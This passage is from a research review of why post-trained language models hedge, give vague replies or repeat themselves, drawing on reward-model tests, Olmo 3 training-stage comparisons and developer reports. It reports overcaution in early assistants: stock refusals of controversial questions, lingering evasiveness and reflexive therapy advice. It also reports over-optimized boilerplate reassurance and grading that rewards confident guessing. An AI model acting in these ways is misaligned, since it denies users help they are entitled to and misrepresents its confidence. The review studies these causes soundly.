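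The reward model Zhou and colleagues used, DeBERTa, had the smallest penalty of the five, so their result did not depend on using an outdated model. DeBERTa also had less accuracy to lose, because it chose correctly only about half the time on a set of math solutions.

In some cases the penalty for expressing doubt outweighed the reward for being correct. On math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a correct answer that expressed doubt above a wrong answer that didn't only 26.5% of the time. The four newer models also scored the plain version of a correct math answer higher in at least 99% of cases, whether or not they could otherwise identify that answer as correct.

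AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it usually preferred wrong answers that expressed doubt. On questions it would otherwise have misjudged, it also chose the doubtful version of the right answer 76.5% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn to favor doubt when it is uncertain, although this one didn't on the other three question sets.

### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how numerical statements of confidence affect reward scores. They took pairs of replies, one better than the other, and added a line stating either high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). In some tests, the two replies differed only in this number. They tested ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO, an assistant trained directly on preferences, whose probabilities can serve as a reward score.

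| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers high confidence on the better reply | 97% | 60% |
| Prefers high confidence on the worse reply | 87% | 59% |
| Chooses the better reply, no confidence stated | 92% | 75% |
| Chooses the better reply when it states low confidence and the worse one states high | 41% | 64% |

A suitable reward would favor low confidence on poor replies, at least when they are poor because they are wrong. ArmoRM almost always favored high confidence, and it chose the worse reply most of the time when that reply stated higher confidence than the better one. Tulu-2-DPO had a much weaker version of the same bias, so the effect depends heavily on how developers build and train the scoring model.

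A confidence score out of ten is unlike ordinary conversation, and the reward models may have treated it as a rating of the reply's quality. Fein and colleagues used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead, and tested whether reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they could answer correctly. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was only 0.35 for the best of the five models and close to zero for DeBERTa.

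### How a mild dislike becomes a strong penalty

According to these tests, much of the bias lies in the reward models, though the evidence is better for vagueness than for doubt. In the vagueness tests, people and reward models judged the same pairs of replies and disagreed. The comparison is less direct for doubt, because Zhou and colleagues' raters compared whole replies that differed in many ways, while the reward model compared replies that differed only in how certain they sounded. People with a mild but consistent preference for plain statements might also choose them nearly every time if they judged the reward model's pairs.

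A consistent tie-breaker could therefore explain why reward models almost always score the plain version of a reply higher, but not why they prefer it so strongly. A mild preference should not produce a gap of 5.89 points or lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one. Zhou and colleagues also found that people relied on plain and emphatic statements about equally, nearly 90% of the time for each, while the reward model scored them more than three points apart.

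Researchers can also remove much of the bias without making reward models noticeably worse at judging quality. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activity on answers with and without expressions of doubt, calculated the average difference, and subtracted that component when the model scored new answers. The average penalty for expressing doubt in a correct answer fell from 22.6 percentage points to about zero, and accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples in which a good reply beat a vague version of a worse one. This cut the skew toward vague replies by about 30 points and the disagreement with people by about 23, with almost no change in general accuracy.

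These results change the second part of the proposed common cause. Most of the reward models penalize wording such as "I think it opened in 1847", sometimes more than they penalize a wrong answer. If preference training favored replies that few raters would fault, it should encourage an unsure assistant to use that wording, because the doubt makes a mistake easier to forgive. "It opened in the nineteenth century" expresses no doubt and is much less likely to be false, so it avoids both penalties. An assistant trained on such scores might become vaguer while sounding more certain. This is an extrapolation, since Bharadwaj and colleagues studied broad overviews, not imprecise dates.

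The third part of the explanation, that the score counts errors but gives no credit for information, also needs changing for these reward models. They often give higher scores to replies that sound certain and seem to cover a lot, which doesn't make those replies correct or informative. This preference cannot easily explain why some assistants express too much doubt, so that behavior needs another explanation, such as instructions telling labelers to reward humility.

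Written scoring rules can treat doubt more favorably. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a 1-to-5 honesty scale that gives 1 point to a confident, entirely wrong answer, 2 to an unconfident wrong answer, and 3 to "I don't know". If a confident right answer earns 5, a model scores better on average by answering than by abstaining when its chance of being right is above 50%. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for generating preference data, uses similar instructions that put correct, confident replies in the same category as replies that express uncertainty precisely.

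Both sets of instructions count a reply as confident if it expresses no uncertainty. By that rule, "the nineteenth century" is a correct and confident answer even when the question asks for the year. An honesty score of this kind would reward an assistant for admitting doubt, but a separate score for helpfulness or following instructions would have to penalize the missing date.

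## Models compared before and after post-training

If raters' preferences make assistants repetitive, the repetition should appear when preference training starts. Researchers who compare one model across the stages of its post-training have mostly measured variety, meaning how much its answers to one prompt differ. In the most detailed study, a model lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before it trained on any comparisons between replies. Preference training then removed a little more or a lot more, depending on how much variety was left and perhaps on the data.

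Earlier work seemed to point to preference training. For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied versions of Meta's base model LLaMA trained to summarize Reddit posts or follow instructions. They sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. Replies to the same prompt were much more alike after RLHF than they were from the supervised model it started with. Similarity between replies to different prompts, which is closer to a test for boilerplate, also increased, but less so and only on some measures.

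However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that the drop was in the summaries. For instruction following, which is closer to an assistant's work, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference. Their comparison also began with the model after supervised fine-tuning, so it couldn't show how much variety that step had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on variety in next-word predictions and in finished replies.

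### Measuring variety in meaning

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) included the base model in their comparison. They used Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the training data and a version of the model from every stage. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that ranged from arithmetic and programming to stories and contested moral questions. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and ignored any reasoning the model wrote before its final answer.

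Their main measure, semantic diversity, uses a second model to turn each reply into a vector, a long list of numbers. Replies with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of replies (120 pairs for 16 replies). For example, if the three pairs among three replies had cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the diversity would be 0.2.

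Across the 15 tasks, the base model averaged 0.32, while two finished assistants averaged 0.12 and 0.11. Karouzos and colleagues also converted the similarities into an effective number of different replies, which is 1 if all 16 replies are identical and 16 if all are unrelated. This number fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

The semantic diversity measure is better at detecting a shared topic than a shared opinion. On a set of questions about values, one assistant's replies had 78% less semantic diversity than the base model's, yet a separate test showed that they still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant was expressing several points of view or was just inconsistent.

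### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3 has three lines of post-training. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the RL-Zero line, the developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's semantic diversity.

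| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The models in the Instruct row were trained from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, not directly from the base model. That fine-tuning had cut variety to 38% of the base level, and a second round, on replies from a wider range of sources, raised it to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader data for the increase, but add that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

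DPO removed about a tenth of the Think model's remaining variety and more than a third of the Instruct model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the Think model having little variety left to lose. When the preferred and rejected replies are both close to what a model already says, there is little for DPO to change.

The two lines ended up at nearly the same level, which makes it hard to attribute the loss of variety to one stage. If supervised fine-tuning and DPO would each have removed the same variety, whichever comes first appears responsible for the whole loss. Measuring how much DPO removes by itself would have required applying it to a model that still had most of its variety.

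The losses also varied by task, which the averages don't show. In the Instruct line, most of the loss from DPO was on summaries, mathematics and predicting the output of programs. Four of the task sets are closer to the requests that draw complaints: general instructions, story prompts, questions about values and real user requests. On these, supervised fine-tuning accounts for an average loss of 56 points and DPO for 9. So for everyday requests, most of the loss came before DPO in both lines.

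The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because they had changed much less than the others and still behaved like a base model, so their 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. On arithmetic problems, the four main RL-Zero versions got 50% to 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A model acting as judge preferred the RL-Zero stories to the base model's only about half the time.

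Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model on a particular task. In the Instruct line, it reduced variety by 37 points on the arithmetic problems, where a program checks the answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, states that this stage had no KL penalty. Variety in the Think line still rose slightly, so reward training without that penalty doesn't always make a model more repetitive.

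### Losing wrong answers and losing variety among right ones

A base model's answers can vary because many of them are wrong, and that variety isn't worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once across all 16 replies and once across only the correct ones. If diversity falls only in the first measure, the model is just making fewer mistakes, but if it falls in both, the model is also giving a narrower range of correct answers.

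| Task | All replies, base → Instruct | Correct replies, base → Instruct | Share of the loss found among correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

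The last column shows the loss among correct replies divided by the loss among all replies. Karouzos and colleagues report lower shares for some tasks, including 38% for MBPP, but also find the largest share on IFEval and the smallest on HumanEval. The base model rarely wrote a working program for HumanEval, so most of its variety came from programs that failed. On IFEval, the loss was almost entirely among good replies.

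Variety among answers is useful even in arithmetic. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers, the base model's accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, because its correct answers agreed with each other while its mistakes varied. The Think model gained only 0.4 points. It was already right 93% of the time, and its samples were so alike that they added almost no evidence.

Taking the most common answer lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on popular misconceptions. The Think model fell from 8.6% to 6.9%, and the base model from 10.0% to 8.6%. The most common answer was often the misconception, which doesn't fit the idea that repetition is a way of avoiding error.

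### Why wording can vary while meaning converges

On story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished Think model, but a measure of how many different word sequences appeared across the stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80. By the effective-number measure, the base model produced about seven kinds of story in 16 attempts, and the Think model produced fewer than three. Yet a judge model chose the Think model's stories over the base model's 97% of the time.

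Part of the rise in varied wording probably comes from the base model's tendency to repeat itself within a story, which lowers its score for varied wording. The rest requires an explanation of how a model can vary its wording while telling the same story. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of subject from the choice of wording in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They argue that fine-tuning data usually cover a narrower range of subjects than the base model's training text. A model that matches the fine-tuning data well will copy that narrow range along with the good writing.

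To test this, Springer and colleagues had models of different sizes write stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another model labeled eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger assistants wrote less varied stories than smaller assistants. The assistants were released products whose post-training included more than supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage. In the researchers' own training runs, which used only supervised fine-tuning, variety fell as they added examples and as the model fitted them more closely.

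They also changed the training to protect the model's choice of subject from fine-tuning. During pretraining, the model learned to write short notes about a document's topic and contents before writing the document. During fine-tuning, it learned to write replies that followed such notes, but the notes did not count toward the training loss, so the data could teach the model how to write without directly teaching it what to write about. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. This is stronger evidence of a cause than the stage comparisons, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and most of the effect disappeared.

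Supervised fine-tuning uses the same likelihood objective as the chatbots of 2015, so repetitive data make a model repetitive even without any preference ratings.

Users cannot easily restore the lost variety by making the sampling more random. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked for a random city. They examined 14 models and found that a few good continuations had most of the probability, while the other good ones were scattered among thousands of bad ones. Flattening the probabilities therefore brings in nonsense along with the missing cities. Cutting off the least probable words keeps out the nonsense but also discards good options at each step. If each of 20 steps keeps 90% of the good continuations, only about 12% of the good sequences remain.

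### Preference training without human preferences

Olmo 3 lost most of its variety before preference training, so preference training alone doesn't explain the loss. But Olmo 3 is a poor test of whether human preferences cause repetition, because its DPO data contain very few human preferences. *Olmo 3* reports that, for the Think line, the developers took the preferred reply in each pair from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected reply from a much weaker one with 0.6 billion, and nobody judged which was better.

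The method of labeling pairs by model size comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which found that it worked about as well as having GPT-4o judge the pairs, except on one test of chat quality. The paper's comparison did not measure variety. In theory, preference training narrows a model mainly because raters prefer familiar text and disagree with each other. Labels based on size can't directly reflect either factor, so the small loss of variety from DPO in the Think line is little evidence about their effects. The Instruct line added pairs judged by a GPT model, and its loss from DPO was much larger. The judgments may have contributed, or the Instruct model may have had more variety to lose.

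Preferences could also have entered through supervised fine-tuning. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million examples, with replies mainly from two other assistants, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line added replies from several GPT models. These teachers had already gone through post-training. If preference training had made a teacher repetitive, Olmo 3 could have learned the repetition from its replies, and in a comparison of stages the loss of variety would appear at the supervised fine-tuning stage. Karouzos and colleagues therefore can't trace the repetition to its original source, though they can identify the stage at which Olmo 3 became repetitive.

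### Training a model toward one side

Researchers can separate the effect of the training method from that of the data by using several methods to teach the same answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with everyday decisions on which reasonable people differ. Each question offers two actions, one for each end of a scale such as individualism to collectivism. For example, a question might ask whether to take a job abroad or stay near one's parents. The researchers trained separate copies of each model toward each end of the six scales. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4), DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

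All three methods made the trained side the model's default. With supervised fine-tuning, models chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even when they had originally leaned the other way. This included questions about work and family, topics left out of training. When the models answered in their own words, they also moved toward the trained side.

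Before training, the models could usually answer from either side if the prompt told them to. As training continued, they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. A weaker KL penalty made this worse in the DPO and RLHF runs. Their ability to argue either side lasted longer in free writing but declined there too. Some models could still write in favor of a view that they no longer picked from two options.

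Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models were refusing the other view or failing to recognize it. They asked the models which of the two answers matched a given view. On most questions where a model couldn't adopt the other side, it also chose the wrong answer here. They then briefly trained the Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and the ability to switch sides both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the trained side mostly remained the default. The recognition prompts closely resembled the prompts for switching sides, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with similar wording.

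These models settled on a definite position that many people would reject, the opposite of a hedge, after training with the same methods that developers use to build assistants. The result shows that the labels matter a great deal, but it doesn't rule out that preference training sometimes favors hedging, since the multiple-choice training offered no middle option and, in the main runs, every label favored the same side. A compromise can win when raters are divided, as in the film example, but a model trained on labels that all favor one side adopts that side and can stop reflecting the other.

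### Models that vary too much

When the labels are one-sided, a one-sided model fits the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* examines what happens when the data contain the normal spread of human answers. It measures the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, then divides the model's figure by the figure for people. The model is too repetitive if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

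Suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% among three answers. Two people then give the same answer with a probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. If a model splits 80%, 10% and 10%, two of its answers match with a probability of 0.66, so the ratio of the model's probability to people's is about 1.7. If people instead split 90% and 10% between two answers and a model splits 60% and 40%, the ratio is about 0.63. That model's answers are too varied because it hasn't learned how strongly people favor the first answer.

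The researchers tested four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four were initially too repetitive, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where similarity was measured by program structure, the initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with some below the human level of 1 and some above it. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the typical ratio toward 1, whether it started above or below.

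The paper also proves a limit on how much the model's variety can differ from people's. The gap between their chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions, which measures how badly the model predicts human answers. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that has learned the human distribution well must therefore have close to human variety. This implies that supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers should fix the repetition that fine-tuning on a few teachers' replies can cause.

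This also changes how to read the figures for Olmo 3, which use the base model as the standard. An assistant that retains 38% of the base model's variety could be less varied than people, or the base model could have been more varied than people. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure human variety on the same prompts, so readers can't tell which is true from the percentages.

### Variety across replies and specificity within one

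All these measures compare several replies with each other, while vagueness is a property of a single reply. Replies can therefore differ from each other and still be vague, or be similar and still be specific.

| | Nearly the same reply each time | A different reply each time |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | "Valparaíso, Chile" | A different named city |
| **Vague** | "Somewhere with good food and friendly people" | A different platitude about travel |

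Replies can become more specific as they become less varied. Asked when a bridge opened, a base model might give five different years and sometimes say only that the bridge is old, so most of its replies are useless. An assistant that answers "1847" every time is as specific as the question requires. The studies of Olmo 3 and of one-sided training therefore partly explain the complaint that assistants repeat themselves, but they don't show whether post-training makes individual replies vaguer.

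To measure how each stage of post-training affects generic replies, researchers would need to compare how many possibilities each reply rules out, using the same model and prompts before and after each stage. They would also need to separate vague replies from specific replies that express uncertainty. The cannonball and pumpkin exchange is a comparison of this kind, but it covers only one prompt.

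## Reports on deployed assistants

Tests of reward models and comparisons of training stages can isolate parts of the training process, but they don't show how a finished assistant responds to users. Developers and outside observers have both described hedging, evasive answers and repetition in deployed assistants. Developers' explanations deserve more weight because developers know how they trained the model, but they rarely tested those explanations. Outsiders usually see only the output, and in one well-known case they blamed a training method that the developer had not used.

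### Hedging in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT "can overly hedge". Given a simple question, it sometimes replied that there was no one answer and listed several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. They suspected that this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Labelers may therefore have favored hedged replies, and the reward model may have learned that preference from them.

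They could have tested this by collecting some rankings without the instruction, or by checking whether their reward model gave hedged replies higher scores. They reported neither test and didn't say how often the model hedged. Still, their explanation would account for hedging, which raters' usual mild dislike of doubt does not explain.

It is also possible that labelers never rewarded hedging itself. They preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and a hedged reply could have won because it followed the request more closely or invented fewer facts. Preference training can preserve a fault if the replies that contain it are better in other ways.

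### Evasive answers in Anthropic's early assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, describes a more extreme version of the problem. Early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, which raters judged separately. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

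Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, gave a more direct explanation. Their earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, giving stock replies such as "I can't answer that", and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The two papers describe the workers' instructions somewhat differently (pick the more harmless reply, or pick the more harmful one), but in both accounts the workers were judging harm, and a reply with no content is harmless. Bai and colleagues note that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

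This account comes closer than any other developer's to the proposed common cause, because the score counted only one kind of fault, harm, and an empty reply was never harmful. Since the score didn't count errors, the account explains why an assistant would refuse a sensitive request, but not why one would answer "the nineteenth century" when asked for the year a bridge opened.

For later tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under the new instructions, the assistant trained on the old ratings scored worse for harmlessness as training went on. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was becoming more evasive and that the workers now penalized this. If so, the workers' opinion of evasive answers depended heavily on the developer's instructions. However, Anthropic had also hired workers through a different company, so the instructions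 were not the only change.

Bai and colleagues then replaced human judgments of harm with those of an AI model, which compared replies using a list of written principles. People continued to judge helpfulness. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, but when it was trained for too long, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. For example, when asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no, explained why, and then assured the user of their worth.

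No person had rated those replies for harmlessness, so this boilerplate can't have come from human raters' taste in harmless answers. Bai and colleagues attribute it to over-optimizing the score. They got more varied replies by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and by making the AI judge's preferences less extreme. In one version, they kept the judge's stated probability that a reply was better between 40% and 60%. The result fits the theory that large differences in reward concentrate a model's output, although they judged the improvement informally.

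### Developers' rules on hedging

Anthropic now tells its models not to hedge needlessly. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behavior the company wants from its assistant, Claude. They reject help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". They also criticize wishy-washy answers given out of unnecessary caution, and pointless warnings or caveats. They class deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice", which breaks their rules on honesty.

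They also discuss a rule similar to the habit Anthropic's researchers saw in 2022. They warn that training Claude to always recommend professional help on emotional topics could teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

The same document says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which sometimes means expressing doubt. It also says Claude should not, by default, share personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. When a user asks for Claude's view on abortion and gets a noncommittal answer, Claude is doing what its developer intended, so it would be wrong to count that answer as a side effect of preference training.

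In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, lists a guideline called "Express uncertainty" and a rule to provide information without giving regulated advice. Either could lead to caveats that OpenAI wants.

Written rules are evidence of what developers want, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behavior may not match their rules. The rules also don't show whether models of 2025 and 2026 hedge more or less than earlier ones. The InstructGPT paper gave no rate of hedging for comparison, and the large studies of recent models described below measured repetition, not needless caveats. To find a trend, researchers would have to choose questions that successive versions of an assistant can all answer, ask each version those questions, and count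 the hedges.

### Similar answers from different companies

Further evidence on repetition comes from Jiang and colleagues, who collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They used 100 of these to test more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. They then compared the replies by cosine similarity, where a score of 1 means that two replies have the same meaning.

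In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, averaged 0.81. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues compared these numbers with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and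 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do seem to repeat themselves, but the share of pairs above 0.8 is two to three times what different ideas would produce, a much smaller gap than the original comparison suggested. The current text of Jiang and colleagues' study describes the figure for unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

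Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the two apparent groups of metaphors for time, rivers and weavers. They had a language model label what each reply compared time to. Among 2,150 replies from 43 of the original study's models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The second group was mostly an artifact of the plotting method, and discovering this made the replies look more concentrated on a single idea. But time was an unusually favorable example of this concentration, because replies about it were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

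In 750 replies from 15 newer models, a lower share, 80.5%, mentioned a river. This is weak evidence that repetition is declining, because the models came from a different set of developers, the prompt was worded slightly differently, and five of the models often listed several metaphors instead of choosing one.

Neither group knows how often people would use the river metaphor. It is ancient, so a model that copied human writing perfectly might also use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

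Jiang and colleagues leave open why different companies' models converge. They suggest pretraining data, post-training, memorization and contamination with other models' output. Any of these could be responsible, and comparing the finished models can't show which are.

They did find one possible link to preference training. They collected 31,250 human judgments and found that reward models agreed less with people when the replies were of similar quality. They concluded that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. In theory, this should make preference training settle on one answer. But correlations usually fall when the range of quality is narrow, so some of the drop in agreement would have appeared even if the reward models were no worse at judging those replies.

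### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Repetition is easier to judge in fiction because researchers can compare models' stories with published novels. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four recent models write 20,000 stories in response to five short prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of the same eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half the stories featured a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

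| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

(Occurrences per million words.)

The models' stories averaged 640 words. At the rates found in the novels, at most about 5% of human passages that long would contain any of the eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno chose the words because they were common in the models' stories, which makes the comparison slightly unfair but can hardly explain the difference between 5% and 88%.

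They searched the post-training data of Olmo 3 for a source. Of its 78,958 stories, only 3.8% included any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. For DPO, they counted only the preferred reply in each pair, so the higher share doesn't by itself show that preference training taught the model to write about Elias. If the rejected replies mentioned lighthouses just as often, DPO would have done little to make the model favor them.

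Hamilton and Mimno concluded that the words' frequency in the training data can't explain how often models use them. Something must have amplified the words, as happened with "I don't know" in the film-subtitle chatbots, but here the cause was probably not a search for the most likely reply.

Many of the other stories in the post-training data used copyrighted characters or adult material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from both, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice. If they are right, Elias would be an example of the proposed preference for replies that few raters would fault. They haven't tested the idea, and it wouldn't explain why the models use the name Elias when thousands of other names are just as safe.

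Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. The chance that two characters in a model's stories shared a name was 7.3% on average. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, new favorites appeared, such as "Hemlock", which one Gemma model used 44 times. They stress that banning names moves the repetition elsewhere, but the overall chance of a match still fell to about 1.6%. The ban also made the names less realistic. In English stories, the share found in official records of real names dropped from 52% to 20%.

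The new favorites suggest that models tend to settle on some name, and that Elias is just the usual one. That would fit the typicality theory, which predicts a general sharpening of the models' probabilities, but the experiment changed the instructions, not the training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say the earlier study traced the Elias pattern to 3,053 training stories. Hamilton and Mimno had found those stories but concluded that their number could not explain the pattern.

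### The wrong explanation for text-davinci-002

A bigger misunderstanding of this kind spread in 2022. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described strange behavior in text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered to software developers. The post, also published on the forum LessWrong, was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF".

Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied in almost the same words each time that there was no one answer, often giving the next word a probability above 99%. OpenAI's older base model, davinci, gave varied replies. When part of text-davinci-002's answer was rewritten and the model continued from there, it usually returned to the same ending, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for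 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. When the sampling was made more random, the text turned to nonsense before it became varied.

RLHF seemed an obvious explanation because reinforcement learning was already known to reduce variety, and many people assumed that text-davinci-002 was the model from the InstructGPT paper. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. Its author had discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months without anyone correcting the mistake, and says it is unclear how the assumption became a certainty.

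OpenAI had used a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The observations were accurate, but they fit FeedME as well as RLHF. Training on a narrow set of top-rated answers could have made the model repetitive. The model could also have picked up the repetition from other models, since Jan Leike of OpenAI said the model-written answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had gone through RLHF, RLHF could still have been the original cause. Labelers' tastes may also have mattered without any reinforcement learning, because their ratings determined which model-written answers the model was trained on.

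Ouyang and colleagues had seen the claim that there was "no one answer" in InstructGPT's replies to simple questions, and the same claim appeared in text-davinci-002's replies about bugs. OpenAI had trained the two models with different methods but the same human feedback data. This hints that the claim came from the data, which included judgments from labelers who had been told to reward humility, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The evidence is weak because text-davinci-002 may have learned the phrase from a model like InstructGPT.

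The random numbers are harder to interpret. If training had only sharpened davinci's preferences, the trained model's favorite number should have been 42, but it was 97. This doesn't refute the typicality theory, because OpenAI may have started from a model other than davinci.

In the comments on the correction, one reader proposed comparing davinci and text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The same reader later doubted that this would settle much, because nobody outside OpenAI knew the models' training data, and suggested instead training several models on known data with different methods. Researchers later did something close to this in the experiments on one-sided training.

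## Experiments that change the score

Few people outside OpenAI or Anthropic can retrain those companies' assistants, but researchers can prompt or train a model under a different scoring rule and see whether its replies change. If the proposed common cause is right, a model should say less when errors are penalized more heavily. Experiments with factual questions, logic puzzles and mathematics mostly confirm this, although training can make a model far more cautious than the scoring rule justifies. They also provide the strongest evidence against a general tendency toward safe replies. AI models are usually graded by giving a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same mark, so a confident guess is the best policy.

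### Why grading for accuracy encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They argue that such answers persist partly because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with a chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. A random birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average.

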